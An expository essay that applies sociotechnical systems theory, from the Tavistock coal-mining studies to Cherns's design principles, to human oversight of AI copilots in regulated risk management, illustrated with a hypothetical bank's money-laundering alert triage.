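# Sociotechnical systems theory and human oversight of AI in regulated risk management

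## Risk management, AI copilots and human oversight: the basic terms

A sociotechnical system is a group of people, their organisation and their tools, treated as one interdependent system that does a job. Sociotechnical systems theory, which grew out of studies of British coal mining around 1950, holds that the performance of such a system depends on how well its parts fit each other. A recent test of this idea is the use of AI tools in banks, hospitals and other regulated bodies to help staff find, assess and control risks. These organisations usually leave the formal decision to a person, assuming that the person will catch the tool's errors. This arrangement is called human oversight, meaning that people are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm. How much harm it prevents depends on both the person and their working conditions, such as the evidence the tool displays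 and the time the firm allows for each case.

### Managing risk in a regulated firm

For a firm, a risk is the effect an uncertain event could have on its goals. Standards and textbooks divide risk management slightly differently, but McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, found broad agreement in the literature on four activities: identifying, assessing, responding to and monitoring risks.

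Money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds so that they look lawful, illustrates each activity. Identification means noticing that the bank has an exposure. For example, a customer could run drug money through the accounts of several shell companies. Assessment means judging how likely that is and how much damage it would do, given the type of customer, the product and the country. The response, or control, is usually to avoid the risk by turning the customer away, reduce it by watching the payments, transfer it to another party or accept it. Transfer suits some risks better than others; the BIS's *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023) gives the example of insurance. Monitoring means checking whether the risk has changed and whether the controls still work. The firm then returns to identification with what it has found, so the four activities form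 a cycle. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, counts reporting as a fifth activity in its *Statements of Position*.

Every firm does some of this, but an industry counts as regulated when the law sets conditions for doing business in it and gives an outside authority the power to check compliance and punish violations. A bank needs a licence, and in most countries so does a hospital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says in *Sound management of risks related to money laundering and financing of terrorism* (2014) that a bank should be able to demonstrate its risk assessment to its supervisor. If the bank decides that it can do without automated monitoring, it should document that decision and show that its alternative is effective. The Committee lists fines, claims against the bank, lost funding and the drain on managers' time among the possible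 consequences of failure.

A regulated firm therefore has to make the right decisions and keep a record from which an outsider can reconstruct them. An analyst who correctly dismisses a warning but doesn't write down the reason has met only the first requirement. This matters for AI tools that draft text because they affect the decision and its record at the same time.

### The three lines

Large firms rarely leave all of this to one department. The usual division of risk work, known as the three lines, runs between business units, an independent risk and compliance function, and internal audit. The Basel Committee applies it to money laundering in this way:

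| Line | Who | Main work on money-laundering risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | Business units, especially staff who deal with customers | Identify, assess and control the risks of their own business; follow the bank's procedures for spotting suspicious transactions |
| Second | The chief anti-money-laundering officer and the compliance function | Test samples of the bank's work, report suspicious transactions to the authorities, warn senior management or the board when managers neglect the procedures |
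| Third | Internal audit | Evaluate the controls independently, including the criteria that trigger automatic alerts |

The IIA, which maintains the general Three Lines Model, reissued it on 8 July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the revision keeps the core structure and expands on accountability and coordination.

In the 2020 version of the model, the IIA stated that responsibility for managing risk remains with first-line roles, so second-line specialists do not take it over from the business. It also stated that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is independent, and it protects that independence by staying out of management decisions.

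An AI tool's place in this scheme affects who is left to check it. The Basel Committee expects the chief anti-money-laundering officer to assess the alerts that monitoring software raises, which puts this work in the second line, although some banks have operations staff do the first pass. A tool that helps with alerts therefore serves the same function that challenges the use of AI elsewhere in the bank. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records meetings with regulated firms in late 2025 at which participants said that second-line caution may delay the deployment of AI. They disagreed about whether so much caution was right.

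### Scoring models, copilots and agents

"AI" in a risk department can mean at least three kinds of tool, and they leave quite different work for the person beside them.

A scoring model takes inputs and returns a number or a category, for example the probability that a card payment is fraudulent or that a borrower will default. The firm decides what to do with the number, usually by setting a threshold above which it blocks a payment or has an analyst review the case. Banks used such models long before the current generation of AI.

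An AI copilot gathers evidence, drafts text or recommends an action, while a person still formally makes the decision. After a warning about a customer, a copilot might retrieve six months of payments, look up the companies that sent or received them, compare the pattern with what the customer said when opening the account, and write two paragraphs that end in a recommendation. The person then has to check an argument based on evidence the copilot selected. This is a different task from reading a score, because a fluent argument can still omit the most important payment.

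An AI agent uses tools to carry out several steps without a person directing each one. In the same case, an agent might ask the customer for an invoice, read the reply, change the customer's risk rating and close the file. Some of these actions may already have had consequences by the time a person reviews them.

The categories overlap in practice. A copilot may contain a scoring model, and it may search for evidence as an agent would, running one query after another, before it makes a recommendation. For oversight, the useful test is who formally makes the decision and when the tool's output takes effect. By that test, many products with "agent" in the name are copilots. Consumer services, at least, are moving towards real delegation. A report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which PYMNTS covered in *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), anticipates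 a move from systems that inform and recommend to agents that act for customers within agreed limits.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight also takes several forms. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI name three, and the labels have since spread through policy and industry.

A human in the loop approves each case before the system's output takes effect. A bank analyst who reads a copilot's recommendation and then presses "close" or "escalate" is in the loop. The analyst is the reviewer, the person who checks a copilot's output on a case before it takes effect.

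A human on the loop watches the system work and can stop it. Suppose the bank let software close low-risk warnings by itself while a team leader tracked the closure rate and looked into anything unusual. The software would close most of these warnings without anyone reading them.

A human in command decides whether and how the organisation uses the system. For example, a head of financial crime is in command if they allow a copilot to handle personal accounts, keep it away from accounts held by foreign banks, and can withdraw it altogether. This authority covers the whole arrangement, including how many reviewers there are and what they may overrule.

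Authors do not use the labels consistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. That researcher is in the loop by the definitions above. The paper's example of "on the loop" is closer to common usage: a system processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person. A firm's statement that it keeps a human in command is therefore worth checking against what that person routinely does.

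One organisation can use all three forms at once, and probably should, because each covers gaps in the others. For example, an analyst in the loop has no authority to withdraw a bad copilot, while an executive in command does but never sees the individual case. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the form to the risk, with lighter supervision where errors do less damage. A high volume of decisions is another reason for lighter supervision of each one. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. A copilot by definition still has a person at the point of decision, so it is the hardest test of whether case-by-case review works.

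### How common such tools are

Estimates of AI use in risk and compliance work vary a good deal, and so do the motives of those who produce them.

In a Moody's survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals, reported in *Human in the loop*, 53% were using or trialling AI, up from 30% in 2023. Moody's sells automated screening to such people and benefits if the market appears to be growing fast, and "using or trialling" can cover anything from a daily tool to one small pilot. In the survey, 42% regarded human oversight as mandatory, which Moody's calls the prevailing view although it is less than half. About 5% were comfortable with systems that run without human involvement.

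The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university centre with less commercial interest in the results, surveyed 628 organisations for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), with support from the UK's foreign ministry. Among financial firms, 57% were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, and 54% were at least piloting it for modelling credit risk. The sample leans towards keen users because it includes 203 financial technology companies, which were further ahead, and 149 traditional institutions. About 55% of the financial firms named the loss of human oversight among the top risks of AI.

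The third source is a survey of 196 UK firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 86% of the firms reported using AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 105 firms gave detailed answers. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Most of those agents are therefore copilots in the terms used here. Firms have some reason to stress human involvement when they describe their controls to their supervisor, so the 2% may be too low.

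All of these figures describe only the firms that responded. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Firm size explains part of the gap, because across the economy larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. In the regulators' survey, as Lewis Silkin notes, ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported. It seems safe to conclude that AI is now common in the risk work of large financial firms and that a person usually still makes the decision. Adoption figures don't measure how often that person catches an error.

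### A running example: triage of money-laundering alerts

The following sections use a recurring hypothetical case about handling alerts from a bank's monitoring software. The software raises many alerts, but few are true positives.

When a customer opens an account, the bank typically records the account's purpose, the activity it expects and, where necessary, the source of the money. It then sets parameters for what counts as unusual, and the software raises an alert when transactions meet them, such as when a small bakery receives a large transfer from abroad. Most alerts have an innocent explanation, such as the bakery's owner having sold a flat in Lisbon, and somebody has to separate these from the rest. Closing an alert means deciding that it needs no further action, while escalating it means sending it for a fuller investigation, which may end in a suspicious transaction report to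 the authorities.

In the example, the bank has 10,000 alerts a month, of which 200 deserve escalation. A copilot triages all of them. It assembles the evidence on each alert, writes a short explanation and recommends one of the two outcomes. Its recommendations fall out as follows:

- It recommends escalating 180 of the 200 alerts that deserve it.
- It also recommends escalating 490 harmless alerts.
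- It recommends closing the other 9,330, and among these are 20 misses.

A miss is a case that needed action but that the copilot recommended closing. A reviewer on the staff of the chief anti-money-laundering officer sees each recommendation and makes the formal decision, so the bank has a human in the loop. The reviewer can rescue a miss by escalating it, but can also overturn a correct recommendation, which is called a wrong reversal.

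All the figures in this example are invented. The example also specifies which 200 alerts deserve escalation, which a real bank would not know. When a real reviewer agrees to close an alert that should have been escalated, the file looks like thousands of properly closed ones, and the bank may never find out unless someone reopens it or the police contact the bank.

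## How sociotechnical theory explains a work system

Sociotechnical theory began as an explanation for the disappointing output of British coal mines after the Second World War. The state had just nationalised the industry, and productivity lagged behind mechanisation. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about a fifth of their shifts. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London research body with roots in psychiatry, was looking for ways to raise output that didn't need much new capital. Its work in the mines produced the theory and the best-known evidence for it.

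### The coal studies

Eric Trist, who led much of this research, recounted its history in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Mechanised longwall mining spread the cycle over a much longer coal face and three shifts. On one shift, men undercut the coal with electrical machines and blasted it loose. On the next, fillers shovelled it on to a conveyor and propped up the roof. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels. Each man had a single task. Nobody at the face was responsible for the whole cycle, so supervisors from outside the groups had to coordinate it, and Trist describes their control as coercive.

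Miners came up with the alternative. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute, revisited his old colliery and found groups working a new seam who swapped roles and shifts with very little supervision. Absence was low and output high. The regional coal board stopped the research, arguing that such groups could never work on a longwall. The Tavistock team later found longwall groups in Durham working this way, under a system known locally as composite working.

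In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared a conventional longwall with a composite one that used the same cutting technology in the same seam at a neighbouring pit. On the conventional longwall, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own pay. On the composite one, 41 men worked as a single group, shared their earnings equally and decided who did which task on which shift.

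| Measure | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |
| The same, after an allowance for poor haulage | 78% | 95% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Possible shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |

Much of the difference came from work that each group left for the next. On the conventional longwall, cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and took little care to keep their props out of the pullers' way. About 32% of working time went on waiting, overtime and work outside the normal cycle. Trist and colleagues attributed 7 percentage points of this to unavoidable causes and 25 to work that one group had made for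 another. Management paid for the extra work, so nobody had much reason to complain. On the composite longwall, such work took up less than 1% of the time.

The supervisors' jobs also differed. Setting the conventional groups' pay involved 170 separate items, and their supervisors spent much of their day bargaining over them. The composite agreement had only seven items, which left the composite groups' supervisors more time for safety and for making sure that supplies arrived. The managers of the conventional longwall had recommended it to the researchers as a normal, well-run operation and at first didn't believe that its organisation was the problem.

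The raw output figures exaggerate the effect. The men on the composite face produced 51% more coal per shift, but their seam had 26 inches of coal and 6 inches of stone, against 21 inches of coal and an inch and a half of stone on the conventional face. The thicker coal helped them and the extra stone slowed them down. Relative to each face's estimated potential, their advantage was about 42%, or about 22% after allowing for poor haulage. That allowance may be too generous, because the haulage was bad partly because managers kept taking repair men away to rescue late faces. In his 1981 history, Trist gives an advantage of 25% for the Durham work and describes the comparison face as similar in every respect except organisation, which is too strong given the differences in seam and haulage.

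The comparison also covered only one pair of coal faces. Trist and colleagues accept that it can establish the direction of the effect but not its size. The men on the composite face had chosen their own teammates, so they may have been keener or more capable from the start.

### Why the parts have to fit

Trist thought job satisfaction and output both depended on how well the people and the equipment fit together. Engineers of the time usually organised work however the machinery seemed to require. Managers then tried to make up for the harm to workers with better pay or friendlier supervision. But the extra work at the coal face came from the structure of the jobs, which these measures left unchanged.

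The theory treats such an organisation as an open system, one that exchanges materials and information with its surroundings and has to keep adjusting to them. Trist took the idea from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. A coal face depends on the supply of empty tubs and on geology that nobody can fully predict, so no plan can specify in advance what every man should do, and somebody has to notice changes and respond to them. The bank's alert desk in the running example is also an open system, because it has to adjust as customers change how they pay, criminals change how they avoid detection, and the staff who open accounts change what they write down.

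Joint optimisation means designing the social and technical parts together for the best fit, instead of perfecting one and adapting the other. Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, named the idea in the 1960s. He argued that equipment follows the laws of natural science while people have their own purposes, so a designer has to respect their differences. Optimising the technology or the social arrangement alone makes the whole perform worse than it could.

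Let P(s, t) be the performance of a work system with social arrangement s and technology t. A firm that designs in sequence keeps its present arrangement, picks the technology that gives the highest P under it, and only then looks for a better arrangement. This sequence can miss the best combination of s and t unless the same technology is best under every arrangement.

Suppose the bank is choosing between two copilots, one that gives reviewers a short summary and one that sets out the full evidence. The invented figures below show how many of the month's 20 misses the reviewers would rescue:

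| Arrangement | Short summary | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present: many alerts per reviewer | 6 | 4 |
| Revised: fewer alerts per reviewer | 7 | 13 |

The short summary currently works better than the full evidence because nobody has time to read it all, so the bank buys the summary. When the bank later gives its reviewers more time, they catch only one more missed case because the summary contains little else to check. Full evidence and more time together would catch 13. The bank could have chosen both from the beginning, but neither change looked worthwhile alone. The combination might still take too much staff time, and the bank can judge that only by comparing whole combinations.

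Whether a particular job works like this is an empirical question. If the short summary had done better in both rows, the bank could safely have chosen its software first. The coal studies are evidence of strong interdependence on a longwall, where every task affected the next, but they can't establish how strong it is at an alert desk.

Emery also distinguished two ways to give an organisation spare capacity. With redundancy of parts, the designer breaks the work into simple jobs and keeps enough replaceable people to fill them. With redundancy of functions, each person can do more than the day's work requires. The conventional longwall relied on redundancy of parts. When the fillers fell behind, the next group couldn't take over without special arrangements, and managers had to send reinforcements. A composite shift that finished early went on to the next task in the cycle.

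Redundancy of parts appeals to firms because narrow jobs are quick to teach and easy to measure, but it becomes a weakness when the work changes. If each analyst on an alert desk handles one type of alert, the desk will struggle with a new fraud that doesn't fit any one type, even when it has plenty of analysts.

### From the coal face to society

Trist applied the theory at three levels. The lowest is the primary work system, which consists of one or more groups doing an identifiable job and the equipment they use. The middle level is the whole organisation, such as a plant, a company or a public agency. The highest is society, including industries, communities and national institutions.

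A case from the East Midlands shows how the levels interact. W. V. Sheppard, a manager there, had invented a machine that cut and loaded coal, and had developed a form of continuous mining. Using this method, groups of 20 to 25 multi-skilled men completed all the operations in a single shift. They all received the same day wage, and productivity was consistently high. Then the union negotiated special pay across the region for operators of new equipment. This divided the groups, and bonuses for other classes of worker divided them further. Within a year or two the conventional system had returned. The men had the same skills as before, but a pay agreement made at the regional level had changed their reasons to work together.

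Changes in how a group works also affect the managers above it. The composite longwall in Durham needed less day-to-day coordination, so one of its three shift managers was no longer needed and some junior supervisors felt that their jobs had vanished. Negotiations between management and the union took a year and might have failed without support from senior managers.

The alert desk has the same structure. The reviewers, the copilot and the case files belong to the primary work system. The bank decides how many reviewers there are, which software they use and how it judges their work. Lawmakers and supervisors outside the bank decide what it must report and what records it must keep. A reviewer who closes an alert in two minutes is responding to all of this, so training that reviewer may not help much if the bank has too few reviewers. Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson later based their accident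 models on a similar hierarchy.

Emery applied the term "sociotechnical" only to operative institutions, which depend directly on equipment and materials for their output. He excluded regulative institutions, which exist mainly to maintain or change values, norms and the balance of power between groups, and for which any technology is secondary. Trist accepted that some organisations are both. He gave the example of a prison with electronic surveillance and a therapeutic community, where the two aims may conflict, and he also regarded hospitals as mixed.

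A compliance department is mixed by this definition. Its alert desk is operative, since analysts can't work through 10,000 alerts without data and software. The department is also regulative, because it upholds the norm that the bank will not handle criminal money even when the business is profitable. Tons per shift measured most of what the mine's owners wanted from the coal face. Alerts closed per hour measure much less of what a bank or its supervisor wants, because a desk may close alerts faster while doing the regulative part of its job worse.

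### Cherns's design principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the theory into advice for designers in 1976. Mumford lists Cherns's nine principles in *Socio-Technical Design*. Four of Cherns's ideas matter most for human oversight: variance control, minimal critical specification, information flow and, from his later revision, authority that matches responsibility.

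A variance is a departure from the expected state of the work that someone must notice and correct. Cherns argued that if designers cannot eliminate a variance, people should control it as close as possible to where it arises. On the conventional longwall, the fillers had to deal with coal that the cuttermen left behind, the pullers had to deal with coal that the fillers left, and each handover made the correction harder.

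Trist describes a procedure for finding such problems, which Emery first developed with workers, technicians and supervisors at a Norwegian paper mill. The analysts break the work into the steps that change the material or product, then look for the key variances, those that significantly affect output, quality or cost. They tabulate how far workers, supervisors and managers control each key variance, and check which variances come from neighbouring departments or pass on to them.

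Suppose a branch employee records a bakery's expected income as £5,000 a month when it should be £50,000. The monitoring software raises an alert on the bakery month after month. A reviewer at the alert desk can close each alert correctly in a few minutes, but the alerts will keep coming if only the branch can correct the profile. The desk's figures will look good because the reviewer closes the alerts quickly, although the work is avoidable. An analysis of variances would trace the problem to the branch.

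This principle has a limit in regulated work. Cherns thought the group that experiences a problem should usually solve it, rather than a separate group such as supervisors. Banks and their regulators deliberately break this rule for some problems, because the people closest to the source may have a reason to hide them. A relationship manager who earns a bonus from a customer shouldn't decide alone whether that customer is suspicious. The three lines exist partly for this reason. A sensible compromise is to correct ordinary errors at the source while independent staff can still see them and reopen the case. The coal studies help little here, because miners on a shared wage had no comparable reason to hide a bad roof from each other.

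Minimal critical specification means that designers should prescribe only what is essential and leave the rest to those who do the work. Cherns also insisted that designers must specify whatever is essential, which can be a lot in a regulated firm, so the principle is not a general preference for fewer rules. A bank may have to require reviewers to write down their reasons for closing an alert, but it probably doesn't need to dictate the order in which they read the evidence. A fixed order could even make it harder for them to follow up something odd.

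Cherns held that information should go first to the place where people need it to act. Mumford contrasts this with bureaucratic firms, which collect figures on a group's efficiency and give them to its managers. By this principle, the results of full investigations would have to reach the reviewers at the alert desk who made the first decision. If the results go only into a quarterly report for the head of compliance, the reviewers cannot learn which of their judgements were wrong.

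Cherns revised the list in 1987 and added a principle of power and authority, which ties responsibility for a job to authority over the resources it requires. Mumford similarly distinguishes groups that have only formal authority to decide from groups that also have the means to use it, such as a good information system. This distinction is useful for testing oversight, because a reviewer may have the authority to overrule the copilot but lack access to the payment records needed to judge when to do so.

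The remaining principles cover the organisation around the job. Designers should involve workers if they want a participative workplace, give people more skills than the daily routine needs, and avoid departmental boundaries that stop people sharing knowledge. Rewards should encourage the behaviour the design depends on, jobs should offer some variety and room to learn, and the design should stay open to revision. According to the summary in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, Cherns defended moving control and information towards the people who do the work on grounds of efficiency and reliability rather than morality, and he left the details of any implementation open. Two banks could therefore both claim to follow the principles and build quite different alert desks.

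### Pay, effort and the evidence

In *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978), Kelly re-examined the case studies behind the theory. He argued that the work groups' autonomy was limited and subordinate to economic goals. He credited much of their success to pay incentives and more intense labour, and less to a better fit between people and technology.

The coal figures give this some support. On the composite longwall, 42% of the men's possible earnings depended on output. The conventional groups were also paid by results, but the two schemes rewarded different things. A cutterman earned more by cutting more yards, whatever state he left the face in, whereas a composite miner earned more only when the whole team got more coal out. A defender of the theory can fairly answer that pay belongs to the social system and that a shared wage is an example of good fit, but can then no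 longer claim that self-management alone produced the gain. A manager persuaded by Kelly might keep the narrow jobs and change only the bonus.

The charge of more intense labour is harder to settle. The composite men spent almost all of their time on productive tasks, against 68% on the conventional longwall. That difference could explain most of the output gap without anyone shovelling faster, though it is slightly overstated because some of the conventional men's extra time did go into moving coal. Kelly could reply that time spent waiting for a conveyor is also rest, and that removing it makes the job more intense. But absence was much lower on the composite longwall, which suggests that the men still found the work more bearable.

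A second comparison by Trist and colleagues held pay constant. It compared the composite longwall with another in the same pit that had the same technology and pay agreement. The men on the second longwall mostly stuck to one task and one place, while those on the first rotated. The men who rotated extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, and their absence rate was 8% rather than 10%. When the seam deteriorated and the work got heavier, single-day absences doubled among the men with fixed places and hardly changed among those who rotated.

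When pay was equal, work organisation had a small effect on output and a larger effect on how well the men coped with strain. This fits Kelly's view that pay drove much of the output gain in the first comparison. But it doesn't prove that view, because both teams already shared responsibility for the whole cycle and so had many of the supposed benefits of composite working.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (Beekun, 1989) is a meta-analysis of 17 studies. Productivity rose more when firms created autonomous groups than when the groups had partial autonomy or none, which supports the theory. It also rose more when firms increased financial incentives, which supports Kelly. The gains were larger outside the United States. They also varied nonlinearly with the length of the intervention, and Beekun took this as evidence that workers were not merely responding temporarily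 to novelty and attention.

Beekun found that interventions that also changed the technology produced a smaller improvement in productivity and a smaller fall in what he calls escape behaviour, such as absence. This is awkward for the theory, because if joint optimisation works as Emery described, changing the social and technical parts together should offer the largest gains. New equipment may have disrupted the work while people learned to use it, or the firms may have changed both parts without designing them to fit. Seventeen studies are too few to separate these explanations, especially as pay, country and autonomy may have varied together. The result is still a warning for banks and hospitals, because introducing a copilot changes the technology.

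Sociotechnical designs have also tended not to last. In one very large organisation that Trist's research centre studied, only two of the 90 work teams that had existed over a ten-year period survived. Layoffs broke up some, but a principal cause was that the rest of the organisation did not support a team once its founder moved on. This happened even to economically successful teams. Mumford reports that many companies experimented with such designs in the 1970s but few had long-term success. She thinks that bureaucracy seemed safer to managers. Shankalal Banker, a union leader in Ahmedabad, told Trist that a successful scheme at one Indian textile mill hadn't spread because the other owners did not want to share power.

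These explanations are plausible, and the Ahmedabad mill still used group working on its automatic looms more than twenty years later. But the explanations also make the theory hard to refute. If good fit explains every success and an unsupportive environment explains every failure, no result can count against the theory. A firm can make it testable by writing down in advance which variances a new design should reduce, who will control them and how soon the improvement should appear.

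The mining evidence is also hard to apply to risk work because Trist attributes the success of autonomous groups to self-regulation, which depends on feedback. The next shift could see the trouble caused by a miner who left the face in a mess, but a wrongly closed alert usually causes no visible trouble. A self-managing group of reviewers could therefore become steadily faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. Cherns's principle of information flow matters more at an alert desk than in a mine, because the bank has to produce the feedback deliberately, for instance by reopening a sample of closed cases.

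### When the tool makes judgements

Early sociotechnical researchers studied machines that moved, cut or wove things, whereas a copilot recommends what to think about a customer. Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, argue that this difference means the theory must be extended. They note that, unlike earlier computing, AI shares in decisions that only people used to make, can learn, and may produce biased or unpredictable output. The technical part of the system may also keep changing after the organisation has adapted to it.

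Xu and Gao respond with nine revised principles derived from a literature review. They replace joint optimisation with "human-centered joint optimization", in which designers optimise the social and AI subsystems to strengthen human abilities as well as overall performance. In their view, people should lead the collaboration with AI and keep ultimate authority over decisions. Their other principles include explainable output, ethical design and systems that adapt to people. They apply these principles at four levels: the individual human–AI system, the organisation, the ecosystem of connected organisations, and society.

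Xu and Gao overstate some of the contrast with the older theory when they describe it as concerned mainly with single organisations and with social arrangements built around a fixed technology. Trist had included a societal level by 1981, and the theory's central criticism was that managers had fitted organisations around machinery. Monitoring isn't new either. Tavistock studies of chemical plants and power stations around 1960 found that workers stood outside the process, interpreting it and keeping it steady. The ecosystem level is a useful addition, since a bank's copilot may run on a model that another company trains and updates. A change to that model can alter the work of every reviewer in the bank without the bank deciding anything.

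Xu and Gao state that people should have the final say, but they pay too little attention to whether people can exercise that authority effectively. By Mumford's distinction, a reviewer without independent evidence has authority but lacks the means to use it. The framework is also unclear about how to resolve conflicts between goals. If the arrangement that catches the most money laundering gives reviewers duller work, "human-centered" optimisation doesn't determine how much detection the bank should give up for better jobs. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their principles still need validation, so for now the framework is better used as a list of things to examine than as evidence that a design works.

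Variance control changes most when a tool makes judgements. Fillers could see any coal the cuttermen left on the face, but a reviewer cannot tell from a copilot's summary alone that it omits an important payment. Nobody works at the point where the error arises, and the people best placed to prevent it may be developers at another company who never see the case. The reviewer is the next person in line, but can correct the omission only if something else on the screen, or their own knowledge of the customer, suggests that a payment is missing.

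## How a copilot shapes a risk decision before anyone reviews it

Before a reviewer opens an alert, the copilot has already selected which records to fetch, which facts to mention and which outcome to recommend. Suppose the bakery in the running example receives £180,000 from Portugal with the payment reference "sale of flat, Lisbon", and the copilot recommends closing the alert. Last spring the branch manager noted that the owner rents her home and has never owned property, but the copilot did not find that note. The alert deserved a full investigation, so it is one of the month's 20 misses.

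### One alert, from intake to reuse

| Step | Input | Output | What drops out of the reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The month's transactions | An alert on the £180,000 transfer | Transactions that did not trigger an alert |
| Retrieval | The alert and the databases the copilot can search | Six months of payments and the account-opening form | Records the copilot did not find, including the branch manager's note |
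| Summary | The retrieved records | Two paragraphs that mention the sale of a flat | The original wording, and any conflicts between records |
| Recommendation | The summary and the bank's policy | "Close" | How near the case came to "escalate" |
| Draft of the official record | The summary and the recommendation | A file note with reasons for closing | Whether the reviewer or the copilot thought of those reasons |
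| Reuse | The closed file | An example of a harmless alert, for training or guidance | The copilot's influence on the decision |

Intake can miss more cases than any later step, and neither the copilot nor the reviewer can catch them because they never see them. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested this on sanctions lists, which name people whose funds banks must freeze. The test used 12,200 synthetic customers, including 1,200 people on the UK or EU list, some with variant spellings or slightly wrong birth dates. Name-matching software raised the alerts, and three language models then cleared or escalated them under a written policy. The software raised no alert on 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while each model wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the rest. The software did worst on Turkish spellings of Arabic names, finding only 69% of them.

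Ranking also keeps some cases from being reviewed. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on the proceeds of fraud. Each week a scoring model ranks 20,000 to 30,000 cases, of which analysts can investigate about 100. In a test on cases that analysts had already reviewed, about one in five of the real mules scored below the cut-off.

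At the retrieval step, a copilot typically turns the alert into search queries and passes the best matches to the language model. It can miss a record because the record's wording differs from the query, because other records rank higher, or because it has no access to the system that holds the record. Lack of access is easy to overlook. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, needs plugins or connectors to reach data outside Microsoft's applications, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, an Australian evaluation. If the bank's branches keep their notes in a system the copilot can't reach, its summary will omit them.

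A copilot's answers can also depend on the user's file permissions. Lamchek and Trieu (2026), in *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, interviewed 14 people involved in trials of the same assistant at two large Australian government units in May and June 2024. The assistant used only the internal documents that each user had permission to open. Two colleagues could therefore ask the same question and get answers based on different files.

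The summary then mixes what a source states with how the copilot interprets it. Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, argue that most AI tools in pharmacy merge the original document, its interpretation and the recommendation, so the user can no longer trace a claim to its origin. They also treat a document's silence as information. A drug leaflet that doesn't mention pregnant women, for example, doesn't establish that the drug is safe for them, but a summary can easily leave that impression. Neves and colleagues work for a pharmacy data company, and their paper proposes a design without testing it. The same problem arises with the bakery. The statement "The payment reference mentions the sale of a flat" is true, but it establishes only what the sender typed.

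A recommendation reduces all this to one word, and the reasons given with it may not be what produced it. One of Huyut's models cleared 17 listed people even though it had rated their names and birth dates as compatible with the list. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong with it.

A copilot saves the most typing when it drafts the official record. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a tool that drafts reports of suspicious activity. In its developers' own evaluation, the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators about 61% of their time. But a reviewer who accepts a draft also adopts its reasons, and the file doesn't show whether the reviewer considered them. Many of Lamchek and Trieu's interviewees had never seen an important document, such as a briefing note, marked as containing AI text. One said a label would make the work look worse.

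Finally, the outcome may shape later decisions. OCBC feeds confirmed outcomes back into its watchlist and training data, where customers cleared by analysts count as innocent. A wrongly closed alert therefore becomes an example of harmless behaviour. The scoring model also uses a customer's links to people the bank has already reported, so failing to report someone can lower the scores of their associates.

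### False statements and missing records

An error of commission is a false statement in the copilot's output, such as a sum that is wrong by a factor of ten. An error of omission is a relevant record missing from the output. A reviewer can look for errors of commission by comparing each statement in the summary with its source, so the summary's length limits the amount of checking. The reviewer has no similar list of omissions to check.

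The copilot writes its summary only from the records it retrieves, so two cases with the same retrieved records can produce the same summary even if the bank's other relevant records differ. A second bakery, for example, might have an identical transfer but no note from the branch manager. If the copilot retrieves the same records for both bakeries and writes the same two paragraphs, the summary is complete for the second bakery but badly incomplete for the first, because it omits the note. A reviewer who has only the summary can't tell which bakery it describes, however carefully they read.

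If a summary doesn't mention the account-opening form, an experienced reviewer may notice, because they know that every customer has one. But that knowledge comes from experience, not from the output, and it won't help them notice that the summary left out a note that most customers' files don't contain.

Links to sources help mainly with errors of commission. Some of Lamchek and Trieu's interviewees followed the assistant's references and found that an answer relied on outdated documents, but no link leads to a record the copilot never retrieved. Lamchek and Trieu also compare the assistant with ordinary search, where an official judges which results look relevant and then reads them. Each step is a chance to notice something odd, and with the assistant a single check of the finished answer replaces them all. An analyst searching by hand might also have missed the branch manager's note,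 but would have known which systems they hadn't searched.

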